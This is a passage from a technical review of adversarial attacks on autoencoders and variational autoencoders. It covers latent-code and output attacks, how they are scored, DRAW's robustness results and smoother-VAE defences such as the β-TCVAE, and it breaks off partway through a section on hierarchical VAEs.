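# Adversarial examples in autoencoders and other unsupervised neural models

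## What an attack means when there is no label to get wrong

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly so that a machine learning model gives an output the attacker wants. The best-known cases come from image classifiers, where a change too small for a person to notice can turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Autoencoders and other models that learn without labels have a similar weakness. People use these models to compress data, generate images, flag unusual inputs and supply internal codes to other software, so a misled autoencoder can do damage even though it doesn't assign labels. Without a label to change, the attacker needs a different target, and researchers have to decide what counts as a successful attack.

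### Training with labels and without

In supervised training, each example comes with a label, which is the answer the model should give. A photograph of a cat, for instance, has the label "cat". Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower a loss, a number that measures how far the model's answers are from the labels. Unsupervised training has no labels, so the loss must be computed from the examples alone. It might measure how much an input changes when the model compresses and then rebuilds it.

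Rebuilding the input is the task of an autoencoder, a network with two halves. The encoder $E$ turns an input $x$ into a latent code $E(x)$, an internal representation that is usually much smaller than the input. The decoder $D$ turns the code back into an output. Training lowers the reconstruction error, the distance between the input and the output, which in the simplest case is

$$\|x - D(E(x))\|_2^2 .$$

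If the code were as large as the input, the network could just copy the input. A small code forces it to keep the patterns that recur in the training data and drop the rest. An autoencoder that has seen only handwritten digits will therefore tend to rebuild digits well and other images badly, which is why some anomaly detectors use the reconstruction error as their score. Sparse autoencoders instead allow the code to have more entries than the input, but only a few can be active at once.

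*Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) introduced the variational autoencoder (VAE), whose encoder outputs a probability distribution over latent codes instead of a single code. The distribution is usually a Gaussian with a mean $\mu_j$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_j$ for each entry of the code. The model draws a code $z$ from this distribution and decodes it. A VAE also has a prior $p(z)$, normally a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, which specifies how likely each code is before any input is given. Decoding a code drawn from the prior gives a new image that resembles the training data.

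For each training input, the VAE's training maximises

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}[\log p(x|z)] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

Here $q(z|x)$ is the encoder's distribution over codes, and $p(x|z)$ is the probability that the decoder assigns to the input given a code. The first term is the expected reconstruction term: draw codes from the encoder's distribution, and average the log-probability that the decoder gives to the original input. It is high when the reconstruction is good. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution lies from another:

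$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \mathbb{E}_{q}[\log q(z) - \log p(z)].$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Subtracting it from the training objective penalises an encoder whose distributions are far from the prior. When the encoder outputs a diagonal Gaussian and the prior is a standard normal, the penalty is exactly $\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j(\mu_j^2+\sigma_j^2-1-\log\sigma_j^2)$.

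The objective is also a lower bound on the log-likelihood $\log p(x)$, the logarithm of the probability that the whole model gives to the input. The bound holds because the gap between the two is another KL divergence, from the encoder's distribution to the true distribution of codes that could have produced $x$, and a KL divergence is never negative. The review chapter *Autoencoders* (2020) explains that raising the bound also improves the encoder's approximation to that true distribution. Computing $\log p(x)$ itself would mean integrating over every possible code, which is normally infeasible, so researchers often use the bound instead.

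Drawing a random code would normally block the calculation of gradients, the derivatives that measure how a small change in one quantity alters another. Kingma and Welling avoided this by computing the code as $z = \mu + \sigma\xi$, where $\xi$ is random noise from outside the network. This lets attackers compute gradients through the whole model, from the output back to the input pixels.

### The attack on classifiers

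Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, gave adversarial examples their name. They took a classifier $f$, an image $x$ with pixel values between 0 and 1, and a wrong label $l$, and looked for the smallest change $r$ that would produce that label:

$$\text{minimise } \|r\|_2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x+r)=l,\;\; x+r\in[0,1]^m .$$

The second condition keeps $x+r$ a valid image of $m$ pixel values. Solving this problem exactly is hard when the model is a neural network, so they instead minimised $c\,|r| + \mathrm{loss}(x+r,\,l)$ and searched for a constant $c$ for which the model gave the resulting image $x+r$ the label $l$.

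Szegedy and colleagues reduced a network's accuracy to zero on MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits, with changes averaging about 0.06 per pixel. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, yet about half of them still received the right label, so the direction of a change matters far more than its size. A classifier on top of a sparse autoencoder was somewhat more resistant, requiring an average change of 0.086 to defeat it completely, compared with 0.058 and 0.065 for two ordinary networks. The attack on it still changed a label, however. The researchers also calculated how much each layer could amplify a perturbation, known as its Lipschitz constant, and later work on smoother VAEs builds on bounds of this kind.

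Researchers measure the size of a change in several ways. The $L_2$ norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixels. The $L_\infty$ norm, or max norm, is the largest change to any single pixel. An attack often has a perturbation budget $\epsilon$, the largest norm the change may have. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives a reason for using the max norm. Ordinary digital images store 8 bits per pixel and discard anything finer than 1/255 of the range, so a classifier should not react to changes below that precision.

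They also explained why tiny changes can have large effects. Take a single linear unit that multiplies each of $n$ pixels by a weight and adds up the results. If the attacker shifts every pixel by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the total moves by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is now the average size of a weight. For 784 pixels, weights of size 0.1 and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the total moves by 7.84. Shifting the same pixels up or down at random would typically move it by only about 0.28, because most of the changes cancel. With $\epsilon$ fixed, the effect of the attack grows with the number of pixels. The argument applies whether or not the unit is part of a classifier.

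For a deep network, the gradient of the loss with respect to the input plays the role that the weights play in a linear model. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues shifts every pixel once, by $\epsilon$, in the direction that raises the loss. On MNIST, with $\epsilon = 0.25$, this gave a simple classifier an error rate of 99.9%.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used many smaller steps, a procedure known as projected gradient descent (PGD). The attacker starts from a random point within the budget, computes the gradient and takes a step of size $\alpha$:

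$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \mathrm{loss}(x^t))\big).$$

The symbol $\Pi$ stands for projection, which moves the image back to the nearest allowed point if the step has left the allowed region. Under the max norm, this means moving back to the limit any pixel that has changed by more than $\epsilon$. Under the $L_2$ norm, it means shrinking the whole perturbation until its length is $\epsilon$. The attacker then repeats the step and the projection, often from several random starts.

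PGD was not guaranteed to find strong attacks, because a network's loss is a complicated function with many peaks. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 starting points for each of several images, and the runs ended at many different points with very similar losses. The researchers conjectured that other attacks relying only on gradients would not do much better. They also used PGD in adversarial training, a defence in which an inner loop searches for the worst perturbation of each training image and an outer loop adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the perturbed image. The experiments used classifiers, so they do not show whether PGD is equally good at maximising an autoencoder's loss.

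In a targeted attack, the attacker tries to produce one chosen output, as Szegedy and colleagues did with the label $l$, while in an untargeted attack the aim is to do as much damage as possible. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and gradients. Without them, a black-box attacker must rely on queries or on perturbations that transfer from another model.

### What changes without labels

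PGD needs a number that depends smoothly on the input, not a label, and an autoencoder supplies several such numbers. But without a label, the attacker has no clear test of success. A classifier has a decision boundary, where its answer changes from one class to another, and an attack either crosses it or does not. An autoencoder outputs an image of hundreds or thousands of continuous values, and a perturbation can spoil it a little, a lot, or in a way that doesn't matter.

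Tabacof, Tavares and Valle (2016), in *Adversarial Images for Variational Autoencoders*, ran into this problem directly. Their attack, like that of Szegedy and colleagues, used a constant to balance the size of the change against its effect. For a classifier, a researcher can adjust the constant until the attack only just succeeds. Without a yes-or-no criterion this was impossible, so they tried 100 values of the constant for each pair of images and plotted how close the reconstruction came to the target against how much the input had changed. (By that measure, autoencoders resisted attack better than classifiers did.)

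Kos, Fischer and Song (2017), in *Adversarial examples for generative models*, used labels to evaluate attacks. They assumed that the data fall into classes a person would recognise, even if training ignored them. An attack succeeds if the reconstruction belongs to the class the attacker wanted, as judged by an additional classifier that works on latent codes. Researchers can then count successes over many images, but the added classifier can itself be fooled. In one test on MNIST, it gave every attacked image the target label, although many of the reconstructions did not show the target digit. Kos and colleagues therefore passed each reconstruction through the encoder again and classified the resulting latent code, which made the judgement more reliable.

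They also described why someone might mount such an attack. A sender and a receiver share a VAE and exchange only latent codes to save bandwidth. The attacker puts a picture of a kitten on a web page. The sender looks at it, sees nothing wrong, and sends its latent code to the receiver, whose decoder produces a different picture, such as a request for money.

Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples can be Effective Data Augmentation for Unsupervised Machine Learning*, reversed the usual definition. They looked for an input as dissimilar as possible from the original whose reconstruction is at least as close to the original as the original's own reconstruction. Such inputs expose errors of generalisation, and retraining on them improved several models. They are less useful for studying security, where the danger is an input that looks harmless but has a large effect. Tabacof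 and colleagues and Kos and colleagues both used the usual definition. The field was slow to take up the unsupervised case. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, a long survey by Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), covered supervised classification and left unsupervised learning for future work.

### Five things to aim at

Most attacks on unsupervised models fit one template. The attacker chooses a perturbation $\delta$, with $\|\delta\|\le\epsilon$ and $x+\delta$ still a valid input, to raise or lower some quantity that the model computes. Some attacks penalize the size of $\delta$ instead of setting the limit $\epsilon$. There are five main choices of quantity.

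The most direct is the **reconstruction**. To make the model output a chosen image $x_t$, the attacker solves

$$\min_\delta \|D(E(x+\delta)) - x_t\| ,$$

and an untargeted attacker maximises the distance to the original $x$ instead. Researchers call this an output attack. In neural image compression, the size of the compressed file offers a further target. *End-to-End Learned Image Coding* (2026), a survey of that field, lists attacks on image distortion, on the coding rate, and on both together.

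A latent attack works on the **latent code** and leaves the decoder out of the optimisation:

$$\min_\delta \Delta\big(E(x+\delta),\,E(x_t)\big).$$

$\Delta$ measures distance. Tabacof and colleagues found that the $L_2$ distance was enough for ordinary autoencoders, while the KL divergence between the two encoder distributions worked better for VAEs. If the codes match, the decoder has almost no information that distinguishes the two inputs.

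The idea came from work on classifiers. In *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2015) altered a "source" image until its activations at a chosen hidden layer resembled those of a "guide" image, with no pixel allowed to change by more than 10 levels out of 255. Although the objective contained no label, the attack also changed how the images were classified. For 100 random pairs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the classifier never gave the altered image the source's class, and in 95% of cases it gave the guide's. The altered image was often the guide's nearest neighbour in the hidden layer. Sabour and colleagues needed a separate technique to turn hidden activations back into pictures. An autoencoder already has a decoder that does this, so an attacker who controls the code largely controls the output.

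An untargeted attack pushes the code as far as possible from where it started. Kos and colleagues tried this without a fixed limit on the perturbation, and it usually failed because distance in latent space can grow without bound and nothing in the objective stops the optimiser at a plausible image. Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026), in *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*, succeeded by maximising $\|E(x)-E(x+\delta)\|_2$ under a strict max-norm limit on $\delta$.

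Some models assign each input a **likelihood**, and people may use it to judge whether an input is typical of the training data. The attacker then solves

$$\max_\delta \log p(x+\delta) \quad\text{or}\quad \min_\delta \log p(x+\delta),$$

depending on whether a strange input should look ordinary or an ordinary one strange. Against a VAE, the bound $\mathcal{L}(x+\delta)$ takes the place of the exact value. Since VAE training raises this bound, lowering it is an instance of a more general attack that Hsu and colleagues describe, in which the attacker maximises the model's own training loss within a norm limit.

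An **anomaly score** based on reconstruction error compares an input with its own reconstruction, $s(x)=d(x,\,D(E(x)))$ for some distance $d$. Someone who wants to slip an abnormal input past the detector solves

$$\min_\delta\, d\big(x+\delta,\; D(E(x+\delta))\big).$$

This attack resembles the output attack, except that the altered input appears on both sides of the comparison, so the reconstruction only has to match that input rather than a particular target image. Applying an alarm threshold to the score also gives a yes-or-no verdict, which autoencoders otherwise lack. Demchenko and colleagues attacked detectors of AI-generated images in the opposite direction. These detectors treat a low error as a sign that an image is synthetic, so the attacker maximises the error to make a fake pass as real. The detectors contain no trained classifier, and the attack doesn't need one because the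 autoencoder and the distance measure are both differentiable.

Finally, some encoders have no decoder, and their users care only about the **similarity** of codes. Contrastive training, for example, pulls together the codes of two altered copies of one image and pushes apart the codes of different images. With a similarity measure such as the cosine of the angle between two codes, the attacker solves

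$$\max_\delta\, \mathrm{sim}\big(E(x+\delta),\,E(x')\big)$$

to make $x$ pass for an unrelated input $x'$, or minimises the similarity to $E(x)$ to separate an image from its own near-copies. Mathematically this is very close to a latent attack, but the harm shows up in a search result or a cluster and not in a reconstructed picture. It does not even require a neural network. *Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images* (2015) recounts how Tatu and colleagues used adversarial noise to make any two images look nearly identical to SIFT, a hand-designed method for describing image features.

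## Making a variational autoencoder reconstruct a different image

Two teams independently carried out the first attacks on variational autoencoders. Both made the model output a specific wrong picture, such as a 0 when the input looked like a 7, and both came to favour attacking the latent code. When they attacked the output directly, one team only blurred it, while the other had some success. A third set of experiments, in 2018, found a model that seemed almost immune to one attack but much weaker against another.

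### A steady trade-off

Tabacof and colleagues, at the University of Campinas in Brazil, first tried the obvious approach, which was to alter the input until the autoencoder's output came close to a target image. This only made the reconstruction blurrier. They then attacked the latent code, the narrowest point of the network, by solving

$$\min_\delta\; \Delta\big(E(x+\delta),\,E(x_t)\big) + C\,\|\delta\| \quad\text{subject to}\quad L \le x+\delta \le U ,$$

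where $x$ is the original image, $x_t$ is the target, and $L$ and $U$ are the lowest and highest valid pixel values. The model's weights stay fixed throughout. The constant $C$ sets the price of distortion. If $C$ is large, the optimiser leaves the image almost unchanged, and if it is small, the optimiser can alter the image until the two codes match.

For a VAE, each code is a distribution, and $\Delta$ is the KL divergence from the attacked image's distribution to the target's. With the usual Gaussian encoder this equals

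$$\sum_j \left[\log\frac{\sigma_{t,j}}{\sigma_{a,j}} + \frac{\sigma_{a,j}^2 + (\mu_{a,j}-\mu_{t,j})^2}{2\sigma_{t,j}^2} - \frac12\right],$$

with $a$ for the attacked image and $t$ for the target. A gap between the two means counts most where $\sigma_{t,j}$ is small, which is where the encoder gives a precise value for the target. An ordinary $L_2$ distance between the means would weight every entry equally, including entries that carry little information about the image.

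The experiments used black-and-white MNIST digits and colour photographs from SVHN (Street View House Numbers). The codes had 20 entries for MNIST and 100 for SVHN. For comparison, the researchers also attacked ordinary autoencoders, whose codes are not random. They first considered a strict limit that would keep the perturbation invisible, as some attacks on classifiers do, but under that limit the reconstructions stayed visibly different from the target. So they ran the attack on each of 25 random pairs of original and target images with 100 values of $C$, from $2^{-20}$ to $2^{20}$. Because a VAE's output is random, they averaged 100 samples for every point.

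Each run gives one point on a plot. The horizontal axis is the size of the distortion, scaled so that 0 means no change and 1 is the $L_2$ distance between the original and target images. The vertical axis is the distance from the output to the target image, scaled so that 1 is the distance from the original's reconstruction to the target and 0 is the distance from the target's own reconstruction to the target. An autoencoder never copies its input perfectly, so 0 is the best an attacker can expect.

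The curves fell in nearly straight lines, so every gain for the attacker required a proportional increase in distortion. Tabacof and colleagues had hoped to see a sudden drop, where a little extra distortion would switch the output to the target. Each line ended at a "hinge", where the attacked image's code was essentially the same as the target's and further distortion didn't help the attacker. The hinge came well before a distortion of 1, so the attack needed less distortion than replacing the original with the target. But distortions as small as those that fool classifiers barely changed the reconstructions. By choosing $C$ by hand, the researchers could find cases where the input still resembled the original and the output approached the target.

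The position of the hinge also gave a rough measure of resistance. VAEs were slightly more resistant than ordinary autoencoders, and the MNIST models were much more resistant than the SVHN models.

### Why a classifier's failure looks sudden

The researchers ran a similar experiment on classifiers, plotting the probability of each class against the distortion. They found a sudden change that they had not seen in the autoencoders, and argued that much of the difference comes from the classifier's last step.

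A classifier's last layer produces one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits $\ell_i$ into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{\ell_i}}{\sum_k e^{\ell_k}} .$$

With two classes, the probability of the first class is $1/(1+e^{-m})$, where $m = \ell_1 - \ell_2$ is the margin. Suppose the margin falls linearly as the distortion $d$ grows, so that $m = 10 - 20d$.

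| Distortion $d$ | Margin | Probability of first class |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 99.995% |
| 0.2 | 6 | 99.8% |
| 0.4 | 2 | 88% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.6 | −2 | 12% |
| 0.8 | −6 | 0.2% |

The margin falls at a constant rate as $d$ increases, but the probability falls by only 12 percentage points between $d = 0$ and $d = 0.4$, then by 76 between $d = 0.4$ and $d = 0.6$. Someone who saw only the probabilities would think that the perturbation had little effect on the classifier at first and then a sudden, large one.

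When Tabacof and colleagues plotted logits instead of probabilities, the classifiers' curves became roughly linear too. Goodfellow and colleagues had similarly found in 2014 that when they changed one MNIST digit in the direction of their fast gradient sign attack, the ten logits were "conspicuously piecewise linear" in the size of the change.

The softmax explains why the change looks sudden, but it can't fully explain why classifiers are easier to attack. It preserves the order of the logits, so the label changes at the same distortion whether we measure logits or probabilities. In the example this happens at $d = 0.5$, and if the logit margin were steeper, it would happen at a smaller distortion regardless of the softmax. An attack on a classifier also only has to put the wrong class ahead, while an attack on an autoencoder has to make the whole reconstruction look like the target image.

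### Three attacks on the same model

Kos and colleagues were more optimistic about the attacker's chances. In their scenario, a sender and a receiver exchange latent codes, and the attacker has a copy of the shared model but cannot control the transmitted data. The sender and receiver could also be the same person at different times, as when a surveillance system compresses its video before another program analyses it. The scenario was hypothetical, though researchers have since attacked real learned image codecs.

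Most of their reported results are for a VAE-GAN, a VAE trained together with a second network called a discriminator. The discriminator learns to distinguish real images from the decoder's output, and the decoder's training uses this judgement in place of a pixel-by-pixel comparison. This produces sharper reconstructions than an ordinary VAE. The researchers tested three attacks, each of which minimises

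$$\lambda\,\|x^*-x\| + \mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}}(x^*),$$

where $x^*$ is the altered image and $\lambda$ sets the price of distortion, as $C$ did above. The attacks differ in the second term.

In the classifier attack, the attacker freezes the encoder, trains a small classifier to predict labels from latent codes, and then uses a standard adversarial attack to make this classifier output the target label. The optimisation does not involve the decoder, so the attacker has to hope that a code classified as "0" will decode into a picture of a 0.

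The VAE-loss attack is an output attack. It uses the model's training loss, but changes the reconstruction term to compare the output for $x^*$ with the model's reconstruction of a target image. This requires running the decoder at every step.

The latent attack minimises the $L_2$ distance between the code of $x^*$ and a target code. The target code can come from a single image or from the average of many. Averaging helps when the attacker wants a digit with a particular slant or line thickness but has no example of one.

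The VAE-loss attack took three to four times as long as the latent attack.

| Attack | MNIST: average $L_2$ change | MNIST: seconds per 1,000 images | SVHN: average $L_2$ change | SVHN: seconds per 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 3.36 | 277 | 1.77 | 274 |
| VAE loss | 3.68 | 734 | 2.36 | 895 |
| Latent | 2.96 | 236 | 2.80 | 242 |

All these attacks used 1,000 optimisation steps on MNIST. The single-step fast gradient sign method, which is very effective against simple classifiers, had little effect. When Kos and colleagues combined it with the VAE loss in an untargeted attack on MNIST, none of the VAE reconstructions they inspected changed class, and only two of the VAE-GAN's did. Random noise of a similar size to the adversarial changes also had no significant effect on the reconstructed digits.

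### Scoring the result automatically

The researchers also used the classifier trained on latent codes to score the attacks, but its labels for the attacked images themselves were unreliable. In the classifier attack on MNIST with 4 as the target, the classifier labelled every attacked image as a 4, although most of the reconstructions looked like 5s.

Their remedy, which they called a reconstruction feedback loop, was to encode the reconstruction $\hat{x}^*$ again and classify the new code:

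$$\hat{x}^* = D(E(x^*)), \qquad \hat{y} = f_{\text{class}}\big(E(\hat{x}^*)\big).$$

The attacker designed the perturbation for the first pass through the encoder. On the second pass, the encoder receives only the decoder's reconstruction, so the label depends much more on what that image shows. According to Kos and colleagues, the loop improved the classifier's accuracy on attacked images by 60% on average. With the loop, the attack that aimed at 4 never succeeded from any starting digit. The attached classifier was therefore much easier to fool than the generative model.

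The experiments used two success rates. The looser one counts every reconstruction whose label differs from the original image's class, and the stricter one counts only those with the label the attacker wanted. Comparing the two can reveal mistakes in the scoring. When the latent attack on MNIST aimed at one randomly chosen 8, the stricter rate was 0% from every starting digit. The looser rate was 100% from every digit except 0, where it was also 0%. This is what would happen if the attack had worked every time and the classifier had labelled the resulting picture as a 0. When the attack aimed at the average code of many 8s, the stricter rate ranged from 12% to 100%, depending on the starting digit. A low score can therefore reflect an unusual target image or a classifier error, even when the attack has worked.

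### No single best attack

On MNIST, the latent and VAE-loss attacks did about equally well, and both clearly beat the classifier attack. On SVHN, the latent attack did much better than the VAE-loss attack. With 0 as the target, about 85 of 100 reconstructions from the latent attack were convincing zeros, compared with about 5 of 100 from the VAE-loss attack. Success rates scored automatically were between 48% and 71% for the latent attack, depending on the starting digit, and between 0% and 6% for the VAE-loss attack. Kos and colleagues could not find any value of $\lambda$ that worked for the classifier attack.

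The SVHN comparison is not perfectly fair. Both attacks used $\lambda = 10$, but a distance between codes and a reconstruction loss are on different scales, so the same $\lambda$ doesn't give distortion the same relative weight. The latent attack changed the images by about 19% more. This probably doesn't account for a gap of 85 to 5, but a smaller $\lambda$ might have helped the VAE-loss attack. The latent attack also altered some inputs too visibly. Of 12 the researchers examined closely, 11 produced a 0, but two of the altered inputs already looked like zeros, and another two could pass for either digit.

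The ranking reversed on CelebA, a collection of more than 200,000 cropped photographs of celebrities' faces. The VAE-loss attack reconstructed the target face better than the latent attack did, and changed the input slightly less on average (an $L_2$ norm of 8.98, against 9.78). The reconstructions were judged by eye because faces have no natural classes. Kos and colleagues concluded that the latent attack was consistently the best, which is hard to reconcile with their results on faces.

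The output attack was much less predictable than the latent attack. In the Campinas experiments by Tabacof and colleagues, it had only blurred the images, but in those by Kos and colleagues it worked on digits and faces and almost always failed on house numbers. Kos and colleagues noted the contradiction but could not explain it, because Tabacof and colleagues had not described their output attack in detail. The results may differ partly because Tabacof and colleagues compared the output with the target image itself, while the VAE-loss attack compares it with the model's reconstruction of the target, which the decoder can certainly produce.

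### One number for resistance

The two teams measured success in ways that were hard to combine. The Campinas plots had to be judged by eye, and the feedback loop needed labels and checked only the class of the output, not whether it looked like the chosen target. In *Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders*, Gondim-Ribeiro, Tabacof and Valle (2018) reduced each plot to a number by measuring the area under its curve. They called the plot a distortion–distortion curve because it shows distortion of the input against the output's remaining distance from the target.

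For each pair of images, they ran the attack with 51 values of $C$, including zero, and joined the points with straight lines. Both axes are scaled as before, so the area under the curve normally lies between 0 and 1, and a larger area means a more resistant model. If the curve falls in a straight line to a hinge at distortion $h$ and then stays at zero, it encloses a triangle with area $h/2$. A score of 0.25 would then mean that the attacker has to change the image by half the distance between the original and the target.

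The researchers used 20 pairs of images from each of MNIST, SVHN and CelebA, and averaged 128 attacks for each point. They compared an ordinary VAE and a convolutional VAE with DRAW, a model by Gregor, Danihelka and colleagues (2015) that builds up an image gradually. Tabacof and colleagues had suggested that DRAW might resist attacks better, because it uses its own errors to correct the reconstruction.

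DRAW keeps a canvas $c$ and adds to it at every step. At step $t$ the encoder receives the input image and an error image,

$$\hat{x}_t = x - \mathrm{sigmoid}(c_{t-1}),$$

which is the difference between the input and what is on the canvas so far. It produces a distribution over codes for that step, and the decoder uses a code sampled from it to decide what to add. DRAW's full latent representation is therefore a sequence of codes, and each depends on the ones before. An attention mechanism also selects which patch of the image to read and which patch of the canvas to change. Without attention, the model reads the whole image and can change the whole canvas at every step.

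Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues tested DRAW with 1 and 16 steps, and with and without attention. They attacked each model through its latent code and through its output. These are the average areas over the three datasets, multiplied by 100.

| Model | Latent attack | Output attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary VAE | 25 | 27 |
| Convolutional VAE | 27 | 33 |
| DRAW, 1 step, no attention | 19 | 27 |
| DRAW, 1 step, attention | 33 | 37 |
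| DRAW, 16 steps, no attention | 75 | 26 |
| DRAW, 16 steps, attention | 95 | 47 |

The 16-step model with attention appears almost invulnerable to the latent attack, but the output attack halves its score. The drop is larger on the harder images, from 96 to 34 on SVHN and from 97 to 40 on CelebA. Without attention, the 16-step model's score falls from 75 to 26, making it no more resistant than an ordinary VAE.

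The score of 95 was suspicious even without the second attack. An attacker can always reach two points on the plot without any optimisation. Leaving the image alone gives the top left corner, and replacing it with the target gives the bottom right corner. A straight line between them has an area of 50. When $C$ is zero, distortion is not penalised, so replacing the image with the target solves the latent attack's problem perfectly. A score as high as 95 suggests that the optimiser was failing to find a solution that existed.

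DRAW's design may explain this. An attacker targeting the latent representation has to match all 16 codes, and each code depends on random samples drawn at earlier steps and on what the decoder has already put on the canvas. The output attack only has to make the final canvas look like the target, and many different sequences of codes might produce a similar picture. Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues did not test this explanation.

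The researchers concluded that both recurrence (the use of repeated steps) and attention make DRAW more resistant. The evidence is stronger for attention, which raised the score under both attacks and at both numbers of steps. Without attention, recurrence helped only against the latent attack. Under the output attack, going from 1 step to 16 changed the score from 27 to 26. The researchers also averaged the scores from the two attacks, which gives 71 for the 16-step model with attention and 51 for the one without. These averages overstate the models' resistance, because a real attacker would use whichever attack works better. Judged by the lower of its two scores, 47 rather than 95, DRAW with 16 steps and attention is still the most resistant model in the table.

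A successful attack proves that a model has a weakness, but if the attack fails, the model may still have one that a method with a different objective or optimiser could find. Any figure for an autoencoder's robustness is therefore an upper estimate that a better attack may lower.

Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues reported that no attack reproduced the target well without an immediately visible change to the input. SVHN was again the easiest dataset to attack. MNIST was the hardest by average score under the output attack, although CelebA, which had seemed likely to be the hardest, was the hardest for some models. The researchers also saw signs that autoencoders with better reconstructions were harder to attack, and said that no such correlation exists for classifiers.

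*Improving VAEs' Robustness to Adversarial Attack* (2019) still described the latent attack as the most effective known attack on VAEs, and *Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders* (2021) called it the best-performing in the literature. Both cited the 2018 experiments, in which the latent attack did slightly better against ordinary VAEs and much worse against 16-step DRAW. More recent results also vary with the model. On the autoencoders inside current image generators, Demchenko and colleagues found that an attack on the reconstruction error did more damage than one on the latent code, although it left more visible traces. In *Revealing Hidden Vulnerabilities in Autoencoders through Gradient Signal Restoration* (2025), Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Roy and colleagues found that both kinds of attack often stall before reaching the most damaging perturbation.

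## Training smoother variational autoencoders, with and without guarantees

The first attacks on VAEs did not show how to train a model that resists them. In *Improving VAEs' Robustness to Adversarial Attack*, Willetts, Camuto and colleagues argued that an attack's success depends on how far a small change to the input can move the latent code, and on how much a small change to the code can alter the reconstruction. A VAE is vulnerable when its encoder and decoder are not smooth. Researchers have since tried to make them smoother, either by changing the training objective or by imposing limits that come with a mathematical guarantee.

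### Gaps between the codes

If the encoder adds almost no noise to its codes, each training image occupies a tiny region of latent space, and a powerful decoder can learn the right output for each region separately. The reconstruction term does not require neighbouring codes to belong to similar images. Willetts and colleagues compared such a model to a lookup table, in which adjacent entries can be unrelated. Training does not constrain the decoder's output in the gaps between regions, because no training image's code falls there, and an attacker can exploit this.

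Noise in the codes counteracts this. If the code distributions of several images overlap, the decoder will sometimes receive the same code for different images. When the reconstruction term is a squared error, the best output for a code $z$ is a weighted average of the training images $x_n$:

$$D(z)=\frac{\sum_n q(z|x_n)\,x_n}{\sum_n q(z|x_n)} .$$

If two images have one-dimensional codes with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ and means a distance $s$ apart, the output changes gradually from one image to the other between the means, and the weight on the second image rises at a rate of at most $s/(4\sigma^2)$. Doubling $\sigma$ cuts this maximum rate to a quarter. An average of two very different images reconstructs both poorly, so training favours overlap between the codes of similar images.

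An ordinary VAE already has noisy codes, but successful attacks suggest that the code distributions of different images don't overlap enough. The simplest way to increase the overlap is to train a β-VAE, which multiplies the KL term of the training objective by a factor $\beta$ greater than 1. This pushes every image's code distribution towards the same prior, so the distributions overlap more, but the codes lose information about the images.

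### Penalising total correlation

Willetts and colleagues looked for a penalty that does less damage. They considered the aggregate posterior, $q(z)=\frac1N\sum_n q(z|x_n)$, which is the distribution of codes over the whole training set of $N$ images. Averaged over that set, the KL term splits into three parts:

$$I(x;z)\;+\;\mathrm{KL}\Big(q(z)\,\Big\|\,\prod_j q(z_j)\Big)\;+\;\sum_j \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z_j)\,\|\,p(z_j)\big).$$

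The mutual information $I(x;z)$ measures how much the code reveals about the input. The middle term is the total correlation, which is zero when the entries of the code are statistically independent. The final sum compares each entry's distribution with the prior. A β-VAE increases the penalty on all three, including the information the decoder needs. The β-TCVAE, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2018, increases only the penalty on total correlation.

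Penalizing total correlation can close gaps between codes. For example, suppose two-entry codes form a ring around the origin. Each entry is sometimes close to zero, so if the entries were independent, some codes would fall in the middle of the ring. Because none do, the total correlation is positive, and training can reduce it by filling the hole. The penalty does not act on a gap that runs straight across latent space parallel to an axis, because such a gap does not make one entry depend on another.

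The aggregate posterior depends on the whole training set, so in practice the penalty is estimated from batches of images. The estimate is biased and needs large batches (Willetts and colleagues used 1,024 images). With small batches, the method behaves much like a β-VAE. In their tests on CelebA, the encoder noise levelled off in a β-VAE but went higher in a β-TCVAE. The β-TCVAE's reconstructions still got worse as $\beta$ rose, though more slowly than the β-VAE's.

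Chen and colleagues had designed the penalty to encourage disentanglement, in which each entry of the code corresponds to one interpretable feature, such as the rotation of a face. Willetts and colleagues found no simple relationship between a model's disentanglement score and its resistance to attack, so the benefit seems to come from the smoother codes.

They first ran latent attacks on models trained on simple shapes, rendered chairs and 3D faces, using 50 different weights for the penalty on the perturbation's size. The attacker's final loss, which combines the remaining distance from the target code with the size of the perturbation, rose sharply as $\beta$ increased from 1, but often fell again at very high values of $\beta$.

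One objection to this result is that a model with poor reconstructions may look robust only because it can't reproduce the attacker's target well. The researchers checked this by comparing the attack's distance from the target with the model's ordinary reconstruction error on the same target. Under latent attacks, the distance grew faster than the error as $\beta$ rose, so poor reconstruction does not explain the whole effect. The difference was much less clear under output attacks.

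### A hierarchy in which every layer matters

A hierarchical VAE has several layers of codes, $z^1$ to $z^L$, and usually gives sharper reconstructions. Willetts and colleagues hoped that it would offset the cost of the penalty. They first tried a chain, in which each layer determines the distribution of the one below:

$$p(x|z^1)\,p(z^1|z^2)\cdots p(z^{L-1}|z^L)\,p(z^L).$$

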